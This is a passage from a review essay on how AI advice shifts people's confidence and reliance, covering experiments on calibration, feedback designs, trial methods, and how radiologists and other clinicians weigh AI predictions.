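
An AI can also influence people's confidence in their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people each make 120 income predictions in three stages of 40. People worked alone in the first and last stages. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the prediction of an AI that was right 80% of the time and reported about 80% confidence on average.

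The gap between people's average confidence and the AI's narrowed by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI was introduced. After the AI was removed, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided by itself while they watched made no significant difference. When people learned after each question whether they were right, their confidence moved less, and the change was no longer significant once they worked alone again.

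Cau and Spano had already found that people adopted the AI's level of confidence in their final answers. Li and colleagues found that the AI also affected people's confidence in their own first answers, and that this effect lasted after they stopped working with the AI. This harmed most participants. Participants were right only 64% of the time, and 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's 80% confidence took them further from their true accuracy.

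However, the experiment had no group that went through all three stages without an AI, and everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence. During the joint stage, 245 of the 270 people were less confident than the AI, so if people grow more confident with practice, that alone would have made them seem to move towards the AI's level. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above that level came down, but regression to the mean would also produce this. The timing supports their explanation, since the gap narrowed in the stage when people saw the AI's confidence. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to an AI that reports either 60% or 90% confidence and check whether the two groups' own confidence diverges.

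Li and colleagues also found that, among the 90 people who had the AI as an adviser, those with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) under-relied on it more (a correlation of 0.34) and over-relied on it less (−0.23). One would expect this if most of the error was overconfidence, but Ma and colleagues had found that worse calibration went with more of both mistakes. However, Li and colleagues counted each mistake as a share of all questions. People who are bad at the task start with more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which gives them more chances to under-rely and fewer to over-rely. Differences in skill could therefore also explain the correlations Li and colleagues found.

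The AI in this experiment was a simple classifier that displayed a percentage. Chatbots more often convey confidence through their wording and the length of their explanations. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have yet to test whether a chatbot's fluent prose also raises people's confidence in their own unaided answers.

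### Choosing advice and being given it

The event-planning experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* help separate the effect of seeing advice from differences between people who ask for it and people who don't. In the first experiment, people's confidence in themselves and in the AI both predicted whether they asked to see its plan. Afterwards, confidence in the AI had risen more among those who asked, and self-confidence had risen more among those who declined. This experiment could not show whether seeing the plan caused these differences.

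In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to two groups. One group received the AI's plan for the second and third of four events, and the other planned all four alone. Seeing the plan raised people's confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ in average self-confidence, although the researchers conclude that the plan raised it. Among people who started with little self-confidence, those who saw the AI's plans finished slightly more confident in themselves than those who didn't. Among people who started with a lot, those who saw the plans finished slightly less confident (p = 0.042). The advice therefore seems to have evened out people's self-confidence more than it raised it.

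The effect did not carry over to the last event, which everyone planned alone. People who had seen the AI's plans were no more confident in themselves than the others. This agrees with the ChatGPT experiment, where unaided estimates did not change, but not with Li and colleagues, who found a lasting effect. Their effect may have lasted because participants saw the AI's confidence on 40 questions of the same kind, while the event planners saw two plans for quite different events.

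The two experiments also differed on calibration, measured as the relationship between people's self-confidence and how complete their plans were. When people could choose whether to get advice, the more confident of those who asked for it wrote slightly less complete plans. When the researchers assigned advice at random, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and seeing advice did not significantly change this relationship.

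The researchers suggest that deciding to rely on the AI disrupts calibration, but copying is a simpler explanation. The AI's plans were more complete than most people's own, and confident people copied less from them, so confidence went with less complete plans. People who had asked for advice also copied more. Their finished plans were over 80% similar to the AI's in 53% of cases, compared with 25% among people who received the advice without asking. The completeness of a mostly copied plan measures copying rather than planning ability, so a person who knows exactly how good they are at planning can still appear miscalibrated.

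### Feedback on how people use the assistant

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people used an assistant while learning a skill. In August 2026, 704 people in the UK practised ten fraction arithmetic problems and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, most could use a chatbot that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if asked.

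After each practice problem, the language model behind the chatbot wrote short feedback for some participants based on their conversation. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding, but it did not tell them to ask for less help. Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used only guidance or no AI, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. Another group got both the feedback and the points.

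| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The feedback reduced the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of answering a test question correctly (1.51). The points had no significant effect on either. The two groups with feedback asked for the full answer on about 12% of problems and scored about 66% on the test, compared with 17% and 60% for the two AI groups without it. The effects look larger as odds ratios because these estimate the change for a given individual, and people varied greatly in how often they asked for answers.

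The evidence for both effects is weaker than the abstract suggests. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test answers. Maier and colleagues had planned one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. The more usual two-sided tests would have put both just above 0.05. The people who got feedback did no better on the test than those who had practised without AI, so the feedback may only have prevented a loss in learning from using the assistant.

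Fewer requests for answers can explain only part of the improvement. Across all the AI groups, people who asked for the full answer on 10% more of the problems had 32% lower odds of getting a test question right. Some of that difference must arise because people who are bad at fractions ask for more answers. But even if asking caused all of it, a drop of 5 percentage points in such requests would account for only about half of the estimated gain. The feedback may also have made people pay more attention to the explanations, or the gain may be partly luck.

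The feedback did not measurably improve people's self-assessment. Before the test, everyone predicted how many of the six questions they would get right, and they rated their confidence after each answer. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their predictions were from their scores, or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. With only six questions, luck has a large effect on both measures, so the test could have missed a small improvement. The feedback also showed people only how much of the work they had handed to the AI, not how well they could do alone.

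People may therefore be able to use an assistant better without an accurate view of their own ability. Those who got feedback seem to have responded to information about what they had just done. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with the feedback (38%) as with the AI alone (39%). But after asking for one, people without feedback asked again on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. Similarly, in Fügener and colleagues' photograph experiment, people delegated more once they had a rule, although their knowledge of themselves had not improved.

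The assistant in this experiment gave reliable answers, so someone who copied them all would have got every practice problem right but learned little. The experiment therefore did not test whether feedback of this kind helps people avoid following wrong advice. It might, by helping them notice that they are accepting a chatbot's answers without checking them. This is plausible because the students who best judged how much they had relied on ChatGPT accepted less of its incorrect advice, but testing it would require an experiment with an assistant that makes mistakes.

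### Practical ways to separate the two estimates

A designer can get the missing first answer by having people try the task before the assistant helps. Li and colleagues did this on every question, so they could measure participants' own accuracy even while the participants were working with an AI. People won't do every task twice when each takes hours, but they could do one in ten alone. After 200 tasks, a person would have 20 unaided results, enough to reveal a large error in self-assessment but not a small one.

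Trying first may also protect skills. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly a thousand school students practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version with safeguards for learning largely avoided this loss. According to Maier and colleagues, the students with the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had done worse later. Maier and colleagues recommend that assistants for learners offer guidance or a chance to try first, and give the full solution only on request. All the assistants in their own experiment worked this way, so they could not test whether it helped. None of these experiments shows that trying first makes people better at judging themselves.

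Asking people to predict their score is easy, but there is little evidence that it corrects their self-assessment without feedback. In the second ChatGPT experiment, people expected a bonus for accurate estimates and still overestimated themselves by nearly 4 problems. Ngai and Gilbert found that predictions helped people judge their memory only when they then learned their actual scores. Li and colleagues' finding that feedback on correctness limited the influence of the AI's confidence also suggests that feedback matters. When people work with a chatbot, someone therefore has to check at least a sample of the results, and score the person's unaided work separately from the work they did with the assistant.

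Designers could also ask users to estimate separately how well they do alone, how well they do with the AI, and how well the AI does alone, as Fernandes and colleagues did. They did not compare people who gave all three estimates with people who gave only one, so nobody knows whether answering the questions makes people more accurate. But designers can use the answers to see what needs correcting. If Fernandes and colleagues had asked only about the assisted score, their participants would have looked mainly overconfident in themselves. The other two estimates suggest that participants should first have been told that ChatGPT got about 14 of the 20 problems right.

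## Deciding whom to correct and checking that it worked

People who use the same AI can need opposite corrections. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and all its users know this. Half of them are right 60% of the time but believe they are right 80% of the time. The other half are right 85% of the time but believe they are right 78% of the time. Each person follows their own judgment or the AI's, whichever they think is more accurate. The table shows what happens if a designer does nothing, persuades everyone to lower their estimate by 10 points, or tells each person their true accuracy.

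| Correction | Weaker users (60%) | Stronger users (85%) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | keep their own answers: 60% | keep their own answers: 85% | 72.5% |
| Everyone's estimate lowered by 10 points | follow the AI: 75% | follow the AI: 75% | 75% |
| Everyone told their true accuracy | follow the AI: 75% | keep their own answers: 85% | 80% |

Lowering everyone's estimate of their own ability raises average accuracy by 2.5 points, but the stronger users lose 10 points. The average estimate goes from 6.5 points too high to 3.5 points too low, while individual estimates are still wrong by 13.5 points on average, as before. If fewer than 40% of the users were weak, the message would lower average accuracy. A designer who has no individual records could instead advise everyone to follow the AI, which gives the same 75% accuracy without making anyone believe something false.

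The most urgent users to correct are those who think they are more accurate than the AI when they are less accurate, or the reverse. This includes the weaker users. The stronger users also misjudge themselves, but for now the error does not lower their accuracy. If an update raised the AI's accuracy to 80%, however, they would start following it, and their accuracy would fall from 85% to 80%. They are therefore worth correcting too, provided the designer has enough of their unaided answers to be sure that their high accuracy is not just luck.

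### Running a trial

A trial of a correction has to separate its effect from luck, practice and the effect of the AI's advice. These steps would do that:

1. Everyone answers two sets of cases without the AI, rates their confidence in each answer and estimates their scores. The researcher uses one set to sort people into overestimators and underestimators, and the other as the baseline.
2. The researcher randomly assigns half of the overestimators to receive the correction, and does the same with the underestimators. Regression to the mean will then affect treated and untreated people equally, so a drop among underestimators like the one after the logic tutorial can't be mistaken for harm.
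3. The control group works through the same practice cases and sees the same right answers, but gets no information about its accuracy or confidence. Both groups learn how accurate the AI is.
4. Everyone answers fresh cases alone. This second unaided score shows whether people have become more skilled, and their confidence ratings show whether they have become better at recognising their mistakes.
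5. Everyone answers more fresh cases as two-stage decisions. The researcher reports how often people rejected correct advice when they were wrong and, separately, how often they accepted wrong advice when they were right.
6. Some weeks later, everyone repeats the unaided and assisted tests on new cases.

Such a trial has to be fairly large. Suppose people's true accuracies typically vary by about 8 points and each person answers 40 cases with advice. Detecting a 5-point difference in final accuracy four times out of five would take about 70 people per group, or 280 in total if overestimators and underestimators are analysed separately. Over-reliance is harder to measure because someone who is right 60% of the time, with an AI that is right 75% of the time, will be right when the AI is wrong in only about six of the 40 cases. A trial large enough to detect better accuracy could therefore miss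 an increase in over-reliance.

Medical researchers have already used some of these methods. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had some radiologists read the same X-rays in four sessions at least two weeks apart, with and without AI predictions. The radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The gap therefore seems to have been long enough for them to forget the advice. None of the experiments on correcting self-assessment has combined all six steps.

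The researcher should also compare people's final accuracy with what they would have scored by always following the AI. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two possible standards for successful oversight: people with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Whether oversight counts as successful can depend on which standard the researcher chooses.

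In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the AI's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right. The published counts imply that the AI was right on 87.5% of the questions, so the physicians would have got 36 more of the 736 answers right by always following it. The similarity of the two rates therefore doesn't show that their reliance was balanced.

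Even if people outperform the AI after a correction, the correction may not have worked. People outperformed the AI after Ma and colleagues' feedback exercise, but they had already been slightly more accurate than the AI before they saw its advice.

### Signs of failure

One sign of failure is that people become less confident without getting better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* found this using a check that other trials could copy. The researchers converted each person's stated probabilities, before and after training, into the probabilities that matched that person's actual results. The conversion undoes the change if someone has only moved every judgment closer to 50% by the same rule, but if they have learned which cases are difficult, their converted probabilities will be more spread out than before. In this study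 the spread barely increased, and it increased no more among people who had seen the AI's probabilities than among those who had seen only its answers.

Another sign is that people accept more advice whether it is right or wrong. In Cau and Spano's study, overconfident people who received two-stage advice ended up agreeing with the AI almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Chanda and colleagues found a related problem with sources. When physicians thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, they adopted 77% of the AI's correct answers that they had missed themselves, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when the AI was wrong, they kept only 35% of their own right answers, compared with 92% when they saw no support. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so the AI's errors may have been harder to spot when the sources looked convincing.

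If accuracy rises only because people follow the AI more often, whether its advice is right or wrong, the designer should check whether the correction works better than simply telling people to follow the AI.

A correction can also become outdated. Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds with an AI they were told was 96% accurate. Over four blocks of ten recordings, its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned a decline without being asked about changes in the system.

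Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly, but participants' confidence in them did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people may have doubted themselves instead of the AI. The experiment had no group with a reliable AI, so tiredness could also have lowered their confidence. But if a faulty AI does make people doubt themselves, they will defer to it more, although its errors are a reason to defer less.

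A designer can easily keep the estimate of the AI's ability up to date by testing every new version on a private set of cases with known answers. If the result changes whether users should prefer the AI's answer or their own, the designer can tell them. The AI may also get worse without an update, for example because it starts receiving different kinds of cases, so the designer has to keep testing it on recent cases.

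### How professionals use AI advice

Most experiments on correcting self-assessment have used students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Professionals have years of practice, and they may have information about a case that the AI lacks. They may also be more attached to their own judgment.

The most detailed evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which 227 radiologists looked for disease in chest X-rays. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the radiologists were unsure and reduced it when they were confident that a disease was absent. Before starting, the radiologists had learned how the AI compared with other radiologists and had seen its output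 for 50 example patients. Only 16% said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate, so general distrust of it is unlikely to be the main reason its predictions did not help on average.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence:

log-odds of final judgment = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds of own judgment.

Someone who correctly combined two independent sources would give each a weight of 1 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). If a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease and the AI's independent evidence should multiply the odds by nine, the chance should rise to 69%, but with the radiologists' weights it rises to only 34%. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent when much of it came from the same X-ray they had already read. Giving the AI too little weight only reduces its benefit, but counting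 shared evidence twice can move a judgment in the wrong direction. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which the AI gave recommendations in words instead of probabilities, also found that people gave the AI too little weight.

It is unclear how much of this comes from radiologists misjudging themselves. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted each radiologist's stated probabilities to match their actual results, and the pattern of benefit and harm remained, so poor calibration can't explain the whole result. But this adjustment doesn't show how the radiologists would have used the AI if they had known their own accuracy.

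Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same 227 radiologists on a wider set of findings. On average, they agreed with the specialists 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without AI, those with a smaller gap between average confidence and accuracy gained more from using it. A gap one standard deviation smaller went with a gain about half a percentage point larger, which is as large as the average gain. The result was not significant when Martin measured calibration with ECE. It is also a correlation, so it does not show that correcting a radiologist's confidence would help.

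*The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2026) found the same relationship in an experiment with online participants. It concluded that people who know they have low ability gain the most from AI, and estimated that removing miscalibration would make AI narrow differences in performance by nearly twice as much.

Radiologists also overrule AI in ordinary hospital work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists. They agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it found no clot but only 84% of those where it found one. In the first year, they rejected 30% of its positive findings. Some of these rejections were probably right, so the figures measure disagreement with the AI, not under-reliance on it.

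Experts may be especially reluctant to take advice. Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithms than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among ear specialists. The AI in that study was right on 95 of 100 images.

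| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accepted the AI's answer after disagreeing | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 65.8% | 89.7% |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 84.0% | 93.8% |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 79.7% | 86.6% |

By these figures, the AI was right in roughly 82% of its disagreements with the professors, compared with about 90% for the senior residents. The professors therefore had somewhat better reason to disagree, but they still accepted its answer less often than that rate justified, and ended up less accurate than doctors who had been much less accurate alone. There were only three professors, so the difference may reflect those individuals more than expertise. The study also had no control group, and the clinicians made their assisted diagnoses three months after their unaided ones, so the residents may have improved partly through experience.

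Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 doctors looking for early cancer in videos of the oesophagus. The four experts were more confident than the others regardless of how well they did. In 16% of decisions, doctors gave a wrong diagnosis although the AI was right. Always following the AI would have raised the share of correct diagnoses by about 11 percentage points, from 74% to 85%. Roser and colleagues suggest a gain of about 16%, but this leaves out the 5% of decisions in which doctors were right and the AI was wrong.

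Professionals can also rely on AI too much. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own but only 50% when shown wrong AI predictions. Withholding those predictions raised accuracy to 55%, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as reassurance. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, and their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy.

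These studies measured how professionals use advice. No experiment seems to have corrected professionals' beliefs about their own accuracy and then tested whether they used an AI better.

### When the AI is much better than the user

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. According to MIT Sloan's account of the review, combinations were most likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content.

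The systems in those experiments are now several years old, and on many tasks current AI performs far better than its users. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), physicians scored 66.9 out of 100 for choosing diagnostic tests in primary care, while Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3. For initial treatment, the scores were 61.2 and 86.6. These are averages, so the AI may not have done better for every patient. Its work was still rated poor or very poor in about 5% of cases, compared with 21% for the physicians.

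People need to know different things about themselves when the AI is stronger. The table compares two imaginary pairs of a person and an AI, assuming the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Person 60% accurate, AI 75% | Person 70% accurate, AI 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeping one's own answer | 60 | 70 |
| Always following the AI | 75 | 98 |
| Choosing the right answer whenever either has it | 90 | 99.4 |

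With the 98% AI, a person who wrongly thinks they are better loses 28 correct answers instead of 15. Knowing which of their own answers are right can add at most 1.4 to the score they would get by always following the AI. Overruling the AI raises their score only if they are more than 21 times as likely to do it when they are right as when they are wrong, because there are 21 cases in which only the AI is right for every one in which only the person is. With the 75% AI, they need to be only twice as likely. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the benefit of knowing where an AI fails also shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable.

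A correction must then mainly get people to defer to the AI, which they often don't do even when it is clearly better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, students solving visual puzzles were right 37% of the time without help. They were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but seeing its answers raised their accuracy to only 49.8%.

People can still improve on an AI's answers if they can check its reasoning. In another experiment in the same paper, people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw its written explanations were right 72.5% of the time. They agreed with 89% of its correct answers and corrected 48% of its wrong ones. But the researchers had chosen the questions to produce that 60% accuracy, which left far more errors to find than there would be with an AI that is right 98%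 of the time.

People can also add information that the AI lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI saw only the X-ray, and giving radiologists the patient's history made them more accurate. An ideal combination of the radiologists' and the AI's judgments would have had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI systems did better than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes.

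A person can contribute in this way without overruling the AI. A doctor who has information about a patient that the AI lacks can add it and ask again, or a formula can combine the doctor's judgment with the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues found that, given the mistakes radiologists made with AI advice, it was best to leave most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. They also calculated that it would be worth giving many more cases to radiologists with AI advice if the radiologists could learn to combine that advice correctly with their own evidence.
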